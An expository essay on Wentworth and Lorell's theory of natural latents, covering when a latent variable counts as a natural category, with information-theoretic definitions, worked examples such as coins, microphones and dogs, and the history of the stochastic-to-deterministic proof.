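# When a latent variable is a natural category and when it is an artefact

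## Natural categories, latent variables and the measures needed to compare them

A natural category is a grouping whose members have many properties in common, such as *dog* or *gold*. Its opposite is a gerrymandered grouping, which somebody creates by stipulation, such as *dog or teapot*. Gerrymandered groupings need not be vague, since anyone who can recognise dogs and teapots can pick out the dogs-or-teapots in a house without a mistake. But they support far fewer inferences. Someone who hears that there is a dog in the next room can infer that it has a heart and a keen nose, that it probably has four legs, and that it may bark at strangers, while someone who hears only that there is a dog or a teapot there can infer almost nothing.

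People expect the members of a natural category to resemble one another in many ways, and expect to learn about the rest from a few members. According to the usual account, set out in Buckner's *Transitional Gradation in the Mind*, it is rational to infer the properties of a kind from a sample because the sample and the whole population are alike in the respects that matter. This likeness also lets scientists discover many true generalisations about the kind. People also expect different observers to agree on what belongs to the category. Two travellers who have never met, and have never seen the same dog, will call the same animals dogs, and neither will group dogs with unrelated things such as teapots.

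People observe fur, muzzles and barking, and they posit the kind *dog* to explain why these occur together. The kind is a latent variable, which is a variable that people don't observe but posit to explain what they do observe. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025), two researchers in AI alignment (the attempt to make AI systems pursue what people intend), propose a mathematical test for the latent variables that different observers can count on sharing. They call a latent variable natural when it captures all and only the information that the parts of a system share.

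### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The definition draws on a broader conjecture, the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that a wide range of minds in the same environment will converge on approximately the same concepts. An abstraction here is a summary of part of the world that drops most of the detail and keeps what is relevant to things far away from that part. A gear contains a huge number of atoms, but an engineer can predict the rest of the gearbox from one number, the angle through which the gear has turned.

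Wentworth (2021), in *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, splits the conjecture into three claims. Abstractability is the claim that most physical systems have such small summaries. Human-compatibility is the claim that these summaries are the concepts people already use. Convergence is the claim that many different kinds of learner will find the same summaries. He regards the first two as empirical and hopes to establish the third partly by proof.

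One good reason to doubt convergence, which Wentworth and Lorell take from the philosopher W. V. Quine, is that two models can make exactly the same predictions and yet have quite different internal structures. In a world that contains only dogs, cats and teapots, a mind could have just two categories, *dog or teapot* and *cat or teapot*. It could still identify everything, because anything in both categories is a teapot, anything in only the first is a dog, and anything in only the second is a cat. It would predict as well as a mind that uses the ordinary three categories, so predictive success alone cannot explain why people use those three.

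Convergence still seems common in practice. Wentworth and Lorell point out that people understand one another's words, that researchers find human-interpretable structure inside neural networks, and that engineers can graft parts of one network onto another. Huh and colleagues (2024) went further and proposed the "Platonic Representation Hypothesis", that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on one statistical model of reality. But the evidence from networks is weaker than it looks. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) lists possible explanations for the convergence, including a bias of the usual training method towards simple representations and the scarcity of representations that can serve many tasks at once. If the bias is responsible, agreement between networks partly reflects how people train them. Networks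 might also agree because they learn from overlapping collections of human-made text and pictures.

Differences between human cultures are the obvious evidence against convergence. McDougall (2021), in *The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, discusses the traditional navigators of Polynesia, whose concepts modern sailors find very hard to follow. The navigators imagine a third island off to the side of their route and track its position against the stars. Some anthropologists thought the island was an emergency refuge, even though it is sometimes wholly imaginary. If humans, with nearly identical brains, can form such different concepts, strong convergence between less similar minds looks doubtful.

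McDougall answers by separating a "unique" version of the hypothesis from a "useful" one, a distinction borrowed from John Maxwell. In the unique version, everyone ends up with the same set of concepts. In the useful version, the environment fixes a limited stock of good concepts, and observers choose from it according to their tools and needs. Wentworth defends something close to the useful version. He grants that a tribe on an equatorial island will have no concept of snow, but he argues that natural abstractions are roughly discrete, so two people who both have a concept of snow will not have concepts that differ by an arbitrarily small amount.

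This is easier to believe but harder to refute, because a defender can attribute almost any disagreement to different needs or observations. *Abstractions are not Natural* illustrates the difficulty with two systems that are identical except that one has a colour camera and the other has a black-and-white camera. If only the first forms a concept of blue, hardly anyone would count that against the hypothesis, because the second never received the relevant observations. A testable version therefore has to specify what the observers have in common. Wentworth and Lorell do this in their theorem by assuming that both observers assign the same probabilities to the same observed variables.

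### The argument from language

One argument for a limited stock of concepts is that children learn words too quickly to be choosing among all possible categories. A one-megabyte image consists of 8,000,000 bits, so there are 2^8,000,000 possible images. A category sorts each of these into members and non-members, so there are 2^(2^8,000,000) possible categories. Each time a teacher labels an image "dog" or "not a dog", the child can rule out at most half of the remaining categories. Learning an arbitrary category would therefore take about 2^8,000,000 labelled images. Wentworth and Lorell make this argument in *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics* with a one-megabit input, and note that even this would require far more examples than there are atoms in the known universe.

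Children need only a handful of labelled examples to learn a word like "dog". Five yes-or-no labels can distinguish at most 2^5 = 32 rules, so a child who hears the word is choosing among very few candidates, and nearly all the work of finding those candidates happened before the child heard it.

That last figure is a little too strict, because a well-chosen example can carry more information than a yes-or-no answer. Xu and Tenenbaum (2007) built this into a model in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*. If a word applies to K objects and a speaker picks n examples at random, the probability of getting those particular examples is (1/K)^n. As examples accumulate, they therefore increasingly favour narrow meanings that fit them over broad ones. If there are ten times as many dogs as Dalmatians, four Dalmatians in a row favour the meaning *Dalmatian* over *dog* by a factor of 10,000, although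 both meanings fit.

Even after the correction, the learner still needs a short list of candidate meanings. Xu and Tenenbaum consider a learner who begins by treating every possible set of objects as an equally likely meaning for a word. This learner's best hypothesis is always the set of exactly the examples seen so far, so the learner never applies the word to anything new. To generalise, a learner must give nearly all logically possible meanings a probability of zero or close to it. The meanings they list as ones to discount include "all dogs plus the Lone Ranger's horse" and things that are dogs if first observed before next Monday but cats if first observed later. The second example resembles the philosopher Nelson Goodman's invented colour word "grue", whose application also depends on a date.

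Their first experiment shows that adults firmly discount such meanings. They showed 22 students a photograph of a single object, such as a Dalmatian, gave it a made-up name such as "fep", and asked them to pick out the other feps from 24 photographs of animals, vegetables and vehicles. On average across the three domains, the students chose 96% of the objects of the same narrow type (the other Dalmatians), 76% of those in the same everyday category (the other dogs) and 9% of those that shared only the broad class (the other animals). They chose objects from outside the broad class less than 0.1% of the time, even though *dog or truck* fits one Dalmatian as well as *dog* does. When the students saw three objects of the same narrow type instead of one, such as three Dalmatians, the figure for the everyday category fell from 76% to 16%, as the model predicts.

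These students already had the concept of a dog, so the experiment is evidence about how people attach a new word to an existing category, not about where the category came from. The argument from language as a whole also leaves that question open, though it establishes that the candidate categories are few and that speakers largely share them. A species whose members all inherited the same peculiar list of candidates would learn words just as fast, even if its list matched no one else's. Showing that the world makes these categories available to any observer takes a further argument, which Wentworth and Lorell try to supply with their theorem.

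### Measuring shared information

The theorem and most attempts to test or repair it rely on a few measures from probability and information theory, which a small example can introduce. An animal behind a closed door is a dog or a cat, with equal probability. Two microphones pick up its calls, and each prints "bark" or "meow". Each microphone is right nine times in ten, whichever animal it is, and their errors are independent.

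A *random variable* is a quantity with several possible values and a probability for each. In the example, the first microphone's printout, X1, is a random variable that is "bark" or "meow" with probability 1/2 each. The *latent variable* is the kind of animal, K, which is "dog" or "cat" with probability 1/2 each. Nobody sees K, but it explains why the printouts tend to match.

*Entropy* measures uncertainty in bits. Its formula is H(K) = −Σ p log2 p, where the sum runs over the possible values of K and p is the probability of each. An even choice between dog and cat has an entropy of 1 bit, and an even choice among four kinds has 2 bits.

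*Conditional entropy*, H(K|X1), is the average uncertainty about K that remains after reading X1. A listener who reads "bark" gives "dog" a probability of 0.9, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty. A conditional entropy of zero would mean that X1 fully determines K, so K is a function of X1.

*Mutual information* is the uncertainty that the reading removes. Here it is I(K;X1) = H(K) − H(K|X1) = 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. It is symmetrical, so knowing the animal also gives 0.53 bits of information about the printout.

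Two variables are *conditionally independent* given a third if, for someone who knows the third, learning one of them does not change the probabilities of the other. The two printouts match 82% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. But for someone who knows that the animal is a dog, a bark from one microphone is no further reason to expect a bark from the other, and the probability of two barks is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

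*KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence* measures how badly an assumed set of probabilities Q fits the true set P. The formula D(P‖Q) = Σ P log2(P/Q) gives the average number of bits lost by someone who predicts with Q. Suppose somebody ignores the animal and treats the printouts as independent, with a probability of 1/4 for each of the four combinations. The true probabilities are 0.41 for two barks, 0.41 for two meows and 0.09 for each mixed pair. The loss is 0.32 bits, which is also the mutual information between the printouts. Within the dog cases alone, or the cat cases alone, the printouts are independent, so assuming independence loses nothing. KL divergence can therefore measure, in bits, how far a proposed latent falls short of explaining why the parts go together.

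Conditional entropy can measure agreement between observers. In *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics*, Wentworth and Lorell ran a standard clustering program twice, from different starting points, on a well-known set of about 150 iris flowers with four measurements each. In each run, the label assigned to a flower had an entropy of about 1.57 bits, close to the 1.58 bits that three equally common labels would give. Given the label from one run, the uncertainty about the label from the other was 0.222 bits, so the runs shared about 1.35 of their 1.57 bits. This was an easy test of convergence, since both "observers" had the same flowers, measurements and method, but it shows how to quantify the claim that two minds mean the same thing by a word.

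### Two senses of "artefact"

A latent that is not natural is an artefact. The describer may have imposed the grouping, as with *dog or teapot*, or it may come from the way somebody collected the data or fitted the model. The 0.222 bits on which the two clustering runs disagree are an example of the second kind, because both runs used the same flowers and the disagreement came from their starting points. In a larger example from McDougall, image classifiers trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs tend to rely on texture where people rely on shape. He suspects this is because the photographs are still, whereas people learn to see in a world that moves.

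New data help detect only one of these faults. If a grouping might be an artefact of the method, an investigator can collect new data or refit the model and see whether the grouping persists. This check can't detect an unnatural category such as *dog or teapot*, which can be used to sort new objects as accurately as old ones.

Categories can also depend on the describer's choice in less obvious ways. Buckner describes a chain of gull populations around the Arctic in which each population interbreeds with its neighbours, but the two at the ends, *Larus fuscus* and *Larus argentatus*, cannot interbreed with each other. The similarities between the birds are real, but biologists who knew all the facts could still disagree about where to draw a line along the chain. Such cases count against Wentworth's claim that natural abstractions are discrete, at least where one kind changes gradually into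 the next.

Neither sense of "artefact" means a man-made object. Teapots are man-made, but *teapot* is a good candidate for a natural category because teapots share a spout, a lid, a handle and a size that suits the hand, and someone who has seen a few can recognise another. The category *dog or thundercloud* is an arbitrary grouping, even though it contains nothing man-made.

We have to test Wentworth and Lorell's definition against these intuitions. Do the latents that satisfy it match the categories people use, from dogs to temperatures? Can a gerrymandered grouping such as *dog or teapot* also satisfy it? If so, what further conditions would exclude such groupings without also excluding *dog*?

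## The formal definition: mediation and redundancy

Wentworth and Lorell start with a system already divided into parts, X1, ..., Xn, and the probability of every combination of their values. A modeller who adds a latent variable, L, can choose how L depends on the parts but can't change these probabilities. L is natural if it satisfies two conditions, mediation and redundancy.

### The two conditions

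*Mediation* means that the parts are independent of one another for anyone who knows L:

P(X1, ..., Xn | L) = P(X1 | L) × ... × P(Xn | L).

If the parts are rolls of a die that may be loaded, early rolls help predict later ones only because they are evidence about the die's bias. Someone who already knows the bias learns nothing more about later rolls from the early ones, so the bias is a mediator.

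*Redundancy* means that each part alone is enough to work out L. For every part Xi there is a decoder, a function fi, such that L = fi(Xi). Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a bicycle photograph cut into small patches. The bicycle's colour is redundant over the patches to the extent that any one of them reveals it.

Real systems rarely satisfy either condition exactly, so each condition has an error, measured in bits. The mediation error is the KL divergence between the true probabilities and those that treat the parts as independent given L. With two parts, it equals the conditional mutual information I(X1;X2|L), which is the information the parts still carry about each other once L is known. With more parts, it is the sum of the separate uncertainties H(Xi|L) minus the joint uncertainty H(X1, ..., Xn|L). The redundancy error for a part Xi is H(L|Xi), the uncertainty about L that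 remains after reading only that part. L is redundant to within e bits if H(L|Xi) ≤ e for every i.

Either condition is trivial to satisfy alone. X1 itself always mediates between X1 and X2, because someone who knows X1 can learn nothing more about it from X2. A constant, such as a label that always reads "thing", is always redundant, because its value is known without looking at any part. The two microphones from the previous section, which each print "bark" or "meow" and are right nine times in ten, show what happens when a latent has to satisfy both conditions, with all figures given in bits.

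| Candidate latent | Mediation error | Uncertainty given X1 | Uncertainty given X2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A constant | 0.32 | 0 | 0 |
| The kind of animal, K | 0 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| The first printout, X1 | 0 | 0 | 0.68 |

None of the three comes close to satisfying both conditions. K explains perfectly why the printouts tend to match, but one printout is poor evidence about K. Now suppose each microphone records nine calls instead of one. K still mediates exactly, and the uncertainty about K given one microphone's recording falls to about 0.005 bits, because nine calls are almost always enough to identify the animal. K is now a natural latent to a very good approximation. Whether a latent is natural therefore depends on both the latent and how much evidence each part contains.

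### Why a mediator determines every redundant variable

The central result is that any mediator L determines any redundant variable R over the same parts. Wentworth and Lorell compare L to a pipe between the parts. R is present at both ends, and information can only pass between the ends through the pipe, so R must be in the pipe as well.

In the exact case with two parts, X1 and X2 are independent once L is fixed, so f1(X1) and f2(X2) are independent too. But both equal R, so they always agree, and two independent variables can always agree only if neither varies. R therefore has a single value for each value of L.

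Wentworth and Lorell prove the approximate version with diagrams, but conditional entropies also give it quickly. The uncertainty about R given L splits into a piece that X1 would remove and a piece that it would not:

H(R|L) = I(R;X1|L) + H(R|L,X1).

The last term is at most H(R|X1), because knowing L as well can't increase the average uncertainty. The other term can only grow if X2 joins R, and it then splits again:

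I(R;X1|L) ≤ I(X1;X2|L) + I(R;X1|L,X2).

Here I(X1;X2|L) is the mediation error. The final term is at most H(R|X2), since X1 can't remove more uncertainty about R than X2 has left. Adding the pieces gives

H(R|L) ≤ I(X1;X2|L) + H(R|X1) + H(R|X2),

which is at most the mediation error of L plus twice the redundancy error of R.

Three properties of natural latents follow. Let N be a natural latent.

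- **N is the smallest mediator.** N is redundant, so every other mediator determines it. Any variable that explains the dependence between the parts contains at least the information in N.
- **N is the largest redundant variable.** N is a mediator, so it determines everything else that an observer could read off each part separately.
- **N is unique up to equivalence.** Two natural latents over the same parts determine each other, so they differ only as a temperature in Celsius differs from the same temperature in Fahrenheit.

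All three hold approximately when the conditions hold approximately. For example, if both latents have a mediation error of at most 0.01 bits and a redundancy error of at most 0.02 bits, each leaves at most 0.05 bits of uncertainty about the other.

Wentworth and Lorell also see the first two properties as reasons to expect natural latents in minds and machines not designed to contain them. A system that has to predict one part from another through a narrow channel will tend to send the smallest sufficient summary, and one that has to keep working when individual inputs fail will tend to track what all its inputs have in common. They offer this as intuition, not as a theorem about learning.

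### Translation between two observers

The translatability theorem applies these properties to two observers, Alice and Bob. It assumes that they agree on how to divide part of the world into X1 and X2, that they assign the same probabilities to X1 and X2, and that each has a latent that mediates between them. They can disagree about everything else. Under these assumptions, Alice's latent is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whichever mediator he uses, if and only if her latent is natural.

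The "if" half is the smallest-mediator property. Bob's latent is a mediator, so it determines Alice's. For the "only if" half, Wentworth and Lorell consider two unhelpful choices Bob could make. He could use X1 itself as his latent, since X1 always mediates, so Alice's latent must be a function of X1. He could also use X2, so her latent must be a function of X2 too. Together these requirements are the redundancy condition. The argument also holds approximately. If Alice wants at most e bits of uncertainty about her latent given Bob's, whichever mediator Bob chooses, her redundancy error can't exceed e.

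The theorem guarantees translation in only one direction, from Alice's latent into Bob's terms. Bob's latent may contain much that Alice's lacks, and he can be sure of translating it into her terms only if it is natural too. The theorem also proves just that a translation exists, so Alice and Bob still have to find out which of their words refer to which latents, as Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge.

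The "only if" half depends on the possibility that Bob might treat a raw recording as his explanation of the world. Few learners would do this, since a mediator like X1 carries every irrelevant detail of one part. If Alice knew that Bob compresses what he learns, a weaker condition than redundancy might be enough. Wentworth and Lorell allow for this by claiming necessity only "absent further constraints". So the theorem identifies the concepts that Alice can count on sharing when she knows nothing about Bob beyond the assumptions. It does not establish that every concept two realistic minds share must be a natural latent.

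### A thousand flips and three flips

Wentworth and Lorell's numerical example uses a coin whose bias, its probability of landing heads, is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. Carol flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, M, which for coin flips is the majority result. She then flips it another 1,000 times. The two batches are X1 and X2, and the bias mediates between them exactly. M is almost redundant, because Carol can read it off X1 with certainty and can nearly always infer it from X2. The uncertainty about M that remains after seeing X2, H(M|X2), is 0.058 bits.

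A rough calculation confirms the figure. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about 0.03, so Carol is substantially uncertain about M only when the bias is within about 0.03 of one half. That happens about 6% of the time, and her uncertainty is then at most one bit.

The theorem limits the uncertainty about M that remains once the bias is known. The mediation error is 0 and the redundancy error is 0.058 bits, so the limit is 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. Counting the two batches separately, as in the inequality above, halves the limit to 0.058 bits, because H(M|X1) is 0.

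M is redundant but not natural. Carol's two batches share about 3.9 bits of information (calculated here from the same model), and M accounts for only 0.94 of them. M's mediation error is therefore about 2.9 bits. Someone who knows only that most flips were heads can't distinguish a bias of 0.55 from one of 0.95, so the exact count in the first batch is still a good predictor of the count in the second.

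By contrast, Wentworth and Lorell point out that two single flips of a coin of unknown bias have no good natural latent, because one flip is too little data to identify the bias. A short derivation extends this to three flips. Suppose that a latent is a function of the first flip alone and also a function of the second alone. All eight sequences of heads and tails are possible, so the first flip can be heads while the second is either heads or tails. The latent must therefore have the same value for both results of the second flip, which makes it a constant that explains none of the dependence between the flips.

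The latent is still a constant if we weaken the redundancy condition so that it only has to be a function of any two of the three flips. Changing one flip leaves the latent unchanged, because the other two already determine it, and any sequence can be turned into any other by changing one flip at a time. The majority result of the three flips does little better as an approximate latent. Two of the flips leave an average of 0.33 bits of uncertainty about it, and its mediation error is 0.16 bits, compared with 0.21 for a constant.

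The size of an error means little until we compare it with the amount of information that the parts share. A constant is within 0.21 bits of being a natural latent over three flips, but 0.21 bits is all the dependence there is to explain.

### Weak and strong redundancy

With more than two parts, redundancy can be strong or weak. Strong redundancy is the condition given so far, that each part alone determines L. Weak redundancy requires only that the remaining parts together determine L when any one part is left out. With two parts, these conditions are the same.

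The loaded die's bias is weakly redundant over 1,000 rolls, to reasonable precision, because any 999 of them give nearly the same estimate of it. It isn't strongly redundant, since a single roll reveals very little about the bias. Wentworth and Lorell first stated their theory with the weak condition, which admits more latents, but the error bound on the guarantee grows with the number of parts. In the later paper they recommend grouping the rolls into two halves of 500, so that each half alone gives a good estimate of the bias and the two-part bound applies.

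The precision of the latent matters. The exact observed frequencies, such as 171 sixes in 1,000 rolls, cannot replace the unknown bias because they fail both conditions. Someone who knows the frequencies and has seen 999 rolls can deduce the last roll by checking which result is missing, so the rolls are not independent given the frequencies. Someone who has seen 999 rolls but doesn't know the frequencies is as unsure of them as of the missing roll. The last digits of the frequencies contain information about individual rolls, which a natural latent has to leave out.

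### Exact natural latents and common information

An exact natural latent exists only if the joint probabilities of X1 and X2 have a particular structure. Redundancy means that f1(X1) always equals f2(X2), and mediation means that X1 and X2 are independent given that shared value. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, a 2025 post by Wentworth and Lorell, describes this structure as a set of blocks. The probabilities can be written in a table with a row for each value of X1 and a column for each value of X2. The cells with nonzero probability must form blocks that have no row or column in common, and X1 and X2 must be independent within each block. The natural latent is the label of the block.

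Suppose a dealer tosses a coin to choose red or blue, then gives each of two players a random numbered card of that colour from separate packs. Each player can see the colour, and the numbers are independent given the colour, so the colour is an exact natural latent. But if the dealer occasionally gives one player the wrong colour, any card can occur with any other. The table of joint probabilities then becomes one block, and the only exact redundant variable is a constant.

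Information theorists had studied both conditions decades earlier, as rival measures of what two variables have in common. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share*, a 2026 post, makes the connection. The older measure, introduced by Gács and Körner in 1973, measures redundancy. It is the entropy of the largest variable that an observer can compute with certainty from either of the two alone. *Gács-Körner common information*, a page in the documentation for the information-theory software library dit, explains it as a game in which isolated players each see one variable and try to write down the most informative symbol on which they will always agree.

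Wyner's measure, which he introduced in 1975, starts from mediation. It is the smallest value of I(X1,X2;L) for any latent L that makes the parts exactly independent. In other words, it is the least information about the parts that a complete explanation of their dependence must contain. Mutual information always lies between the two:

Gács–Körner ≤ I(X1;X2) ≤ Wyner.

An example from the same post shows how much they can differ. X1 is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and X2 is a copy of X1 that noise flips 10% of the time.

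- **Gács–Körner: 0 bits.** All four combinations of values can occur, so two players who must never disagree can only write down a constant.
- **Mutual information: 0.531 bits.** This is the same figure as for the animal and a single printout, which are related in the same way.
- **Wyner: 0.873 bits.** The best mediator is a hidden fair bit of which X1 and X2 are both noisy copies. If each copy is wrong with probability a, the two differ with probability 2a(1 − a). Setting this to 0.1 gives a ≈ 0.053, and an error of that probability has an entropy of about 0.298 bits. X1 and X2 together have 2 − 0.531 = 1.469 bits of entropy, of which 2 × 0.298 is private noise, which leaves 0.873.

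With noise this mild, no information can be recovered with certainty from each of the two sides separately, though their mutual information is about half a bit. The simplest latent variable that fully explains the dependence between them carries nearly seven eighths of a bit.

An exact natural latent exists if and only if the Gács–Körner measure, the mutual information and Wyner's measure are all equal. If N is natural, it can be computed from either side, so the Gács–Körner measure is at least H(N). N also explains all the dependence between the two sides, so Wyner's measure is at most H(N). The mutual information always lies between the Gács–Körner measure and Wyner's, so all three must equal H(N). Conversely, if the largest variable that can be computed from either side contains all the mutual information, it leaves no dependence unexplained, so it is also a mediator and therefore a natural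 latent.

Even a little noise can break this equality. If X2 is a perfect copy of X1, all three measures equal 1 bit. If an independent fair bit replaces the copy 1% of the time, the mutual information falls only to 0.955 bits, but the Gács–Körner measure drops to 0. Almost any noise destroys an exact natural latent, so the theory is useful only if approximate natural latents are good enough.

### Deterministic and stochastic latents

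The definition used so far is called *deterministic* because each part must nearly determine L. Wentworth and Lorell began with a more lenient *stochastic* definition, which keeps mediation but requires only that, once we know one part, the other adds nothing about L. With two parts, the stochastic redundancy errors are I(L;X2|X1) and I(L;X1|X2). Under this definition, L can remain uncertain even after we have seen both parts, as long as each part alone gives the same probabilities for L.

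The difference between the definitions is irrelevant noise. If someone takes a stochastic natural latent and attaches the result of an unrelated coin toss, the combination still satisfies the stochastic conditions, because neither part has any bearing on the toss. It fails the deterministic conditions by a whole bit. In general

H(L|X1) = I(L;X2|X1) + H(L|X1,X2),

so the deterministic error is the stochastic error plus whatever uncertainty both parts together fail to remove. For the kind of animal and the two single-call microphones, the 0.47 bits consist of 0.21 bits that the second microphone would supply and 0.26 bits that neither would.

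The stochastic definition also gives a weaker translation guarantee. Two stochastic natural latents over the same parts must carry the same information about them, but each can contain noise that the other lacks, so neither has to be a function of the other. Wentworth and Lorell say this left an "ugly and confusing caveat" throughout an earlier version of their paper, and they rebuilt the final version on the deterministic definition. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* shows that the deterministic definition also makes the proofs shorter and the error bounds better.

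### How small the errors can be

Mediation and redundancy trade off, because a latent needs enough information to explain the dependence between the parts but no more than each part reveals. *Natural latent maximizes sum of mutual information with each observable* formalizes this tradeoff for latents that are functions of the parts. At any given entropy, the best latent is the one with the largest sum of mutual information with the individual parts. Raising the entropy then reduces the mediation error and increases the redundancy errors.

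*Approximate natural latents have exact prices*, another 2026 post, derives an identity that holds for any latent over any two parts:

I(L;X1|X2) + I(L;X2|X1) = [I(L;X1,X2) − I(X1;X2)] + I(X1;X2|L).

The left side contains the two stochastic redundancy errors. The bracket is the information in L minus the information the parts share, and the last term is the mediation error. If the mediation error is zero, the redundancy errors must add up to at least the gap between Wyner's measure and the mutual information. For the bit with a 10% chance of flipping, this gap is 0.873 − 0.531 = 0.342 bits.

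The post works out the whole trade-off for Gaussian variables, which follow bell curves. When their correlation is ρ, an exact mediator has a redundancy error of at least ½ log2(1 + ρ) bits for the worse of the two parts. This minimum rises towards half a bit as the parts become more alike, but drops to zero when they are identical. Accepting a little mediation error lowers the redundancy error considerably. At a correlation of 0.8, leaving 0.05 bits of dependence unexplained lowers it from 0.42 to 0.26 bits. But no choice makes both errors small, and for highly correlated parts the best balance leaves each at about 0.21 bits.

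The same half bit appears with the loaded die, which Wentworth and Lorell use as a standard example of a natural latent. Alice sees one long run of rolls and Bob sees another of the same length. Bob's run would double Alice's data and halve the variance of her estimate. Halving the variance provides half a bit of information however much data she already has, so longer runs don't remove this error.

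The bias can still be approximately natural, but the error has to be judged as a fraction of the information that the two runs share. That information grows by about half a bit each time the runs double in length, so the error becomes a smaller fraction of it even though it doesn't shrink in bits. Wentworth and Lorell's phrase "to reasonable precision" is therefore essential. If Carol rounds the frequency of heads in the first of her two batches of 1,000 flips to one of sixteen equal intervals, a calculation from the same model gives a redundancy error of about 0.7 bits and a mediation error of about 0.6, out of 3.9 bits shared. Wider intervals would lower the redundancy error but leave more of the dependence between the batches unexplained.

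Latents with a few well-separated values can have a far smaller redundancy error. With nine calls per microphone, the error for the kind of animal was about 0.005 bits, and each further call reduces it by a large factor because no continuous range of animals lies between the dog and the cat. The definition therefore fits sharply distinct kinds more closely than it fits continuous quantities.

### Passing from stochastic to deterministic

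A stochastic natural latent is easier to look for in data, but a deterministic one gives a stronger guarantee, so it would help to know that a deterministic one exists whenever a stochastic one does. This is true in the exact case, because the probabilities must have the block shape and the block label is a deterministic natural latent.

The approximate case went unproven for more than a year. Wentworth and Lorell offered a bounty for a proof in April 2025. That August they announced their own, in which the deterministic errors were at most nine times the stochastic ones. Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood then found an invalid step. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge in a note added to *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* that they could not repair it.

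In *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic*, Lorell (2026) announced a new proof, which he produced with the help of language models and wrote in Lean, a programming language that mechanically checks each step of a proof. The proof shows that, for any two parts with finitely many values, there is a function of the parts whose mediation error and two deterministic redundancy errors add up to at most 1,771 times the corresponding stochastic total for any latent. A commenter who had independently formalised the conjecture confirmed that the proof also establishes his version, which reduces the risk that the computer checked the wrong statement.

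The result settles the question in principle, but the large constant C limits its practical value. Later improvements reported in the comments lower C to 96. With that value, a stochastic latent with a total error of 0.01 bits guarantees only that a deterministic one exists with a total error below 0.96 bits. The true constant may be much smaller. Lorell's numerical tests suggested a value near 2, and a commenter has since shown that it is at least 1.948.

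The proof covers only the sum of the errors. A stronger version, in which a latent can be made deterministic without increasing its mediation error and with at most a fixed multiple of its redundancy error, is false. A counterexample in the comments, which a reader obtained from the AI model Claude Opus 5, again uses a fair bit and a noisy copy. Suppose the copy is wrong 10% of the time, and the latent reveals X1 one time in ten and is otherwise blank. This latent has a mediation error of 0.48 bits and a redundancy error of 0.047 bits. A constant has a mediation error of 0.53 bits, which is higher than the original. Any other function of the parts has a total redundancy error of at least 0.47 bits, ten times the original. This ratio grows without limit as the latent reveals X1 more rarely.

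Another commenter reports Lean proofs of similar bounds for more than two parts, under weak redundancy, strong redundancy and everything between them. The constants in these bounds depend on the number of parts.

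## How everyday categories fit the definition

Testing whether *dog* is a natural latent requires first choosing the parts. They could be features of one animal, such as its face, bark and genome, or large groups of dogs. These choices lead to different latents, and the word "dog" seems to need both. The *membership latent* is the kind that a single animal belongs to. The *parameter latent* consists of the general properties of dogs, such as how many legs they usually have and how much their weights vary.

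### What kind of animal this is

An observer can usually tell that an animal is a dog from its face alone, its bark alone or its genome alone, as Wentworth and Lorell point out in their 2024 post *Natural Latents: The Concepts*. Membership in the category is therefore redundant over these features, and it also explains much of the dependence between them. A bark is good evidence about the shape of an unseen animal's teeth, but someone who already knows that the animal is a dog learns almost nothing more about them from the bark.

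Mediation is the weaker half of the claim. A dog with big paws probably has a big skull, and knowing that the animal is a dog doesn't remove this correlation, because both depend on the dog's size. Wentworth and Lorell claim only that "lots of" an animal's properties should become independent for someone who knows its kind. They also allow a latent to be natural conditional on background information, so membership might still mediate between an animal's features if the observer already knows its size. Whether membership is natural then depends on what the observer counts as background.

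*Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics* also measures how redundant the cluster labels of the iris flowers described earlier are over the four measurements. The test is for weak redundancy, which means calculating how much information about the label is lost when one measurement is left out. Leaving out sepal width removed 0.011 bits in one run and 0.004 in the other. Leaving out petal width removed the most, 0.089 and 0.177 bits, out of about 1.57. Based on these losses, each run's label should leave at most 0.444 bits of uncertainty about the other's, provided that both runs make the same predictions about new flowers. The observed uncertainty was half that.

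The experiment tested redundancy but not mediation, because the clustering program assumes that the measurements are independent within each cluster, which makes the mediation error exactly zero. In real flowers of one species, longer petals may well also be wider.

### What dogs are like

For the parameter latent, Wentworth and Lorell use large sets of dogs as the parts. Each set has 1,000 or 10,000 dogs picked at random, and no dog is in more than one set. The sets are large because each part has to reveal the latent's value, which a single dog can't do. A dog that has lost a leg would suggest that dogs have three, and even a typical dog doesn't show how common three-legged dogs are. If one dog in a hundred has three legs, a set of 1,000 will contain about 10 such dogs, give or take 3, and a set of 10,000 will contain about 100, give or take 10. Either set gives a fair estimate of the proportion,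 just as a long run of rolls gives a fair estimate of a die's bias.

The sets have to be random because a set of dachshunds and a set of greyhounds would lead to very different conclusions about dogs' legs. They also have to be independent given the general properties of dogs. Close relatives break this condition, since a puppy's coat is evidence about its littermates' coats even for someone who knows everything about dogs in general. But an investigator can keep littermates in the same set, and most other pairs of dogs are nearly independent. Wentworth and Lorell expect many different choices of sets to give approximately the same latent.

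The sets must be larger when members of the kind vary more. *Interoperable High Level Structures* (2024) gives the example of the mai tai, a cocktail whose typical chemical composition a chemist could learn from one or a few glasses. Averages of quantities with huge outliers are at the other extreme, and a reader of *Natural Latents: The Concepts* offered them as a counterexample. One person with a billion dollars adds a million dollars to the average wealth of a random group of 1,000 people, so two such groups can have very different averages. The reader suggested that the rate at which larger fortunes become rarer is a better candidate for a natural latent, because ordinary samples can reveal it.

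Nobody knows the full value of the parameter latent for dogs. It includes the typical dog genome, which is about 1.2 gigabytes and which nobody could discover just by looking at dogs. No human mind contains this latent, which complicates the argument that minds track natural latents because those latents are the smallest sufficient summaries. Wentworth and Lorell reply that people use the latent to organise their knowledge without knowing its value. People treat dogs as nearly independent given some general properties, but know only a few of those properties. Wentworth and Lorell consider it an open question why this is useful.

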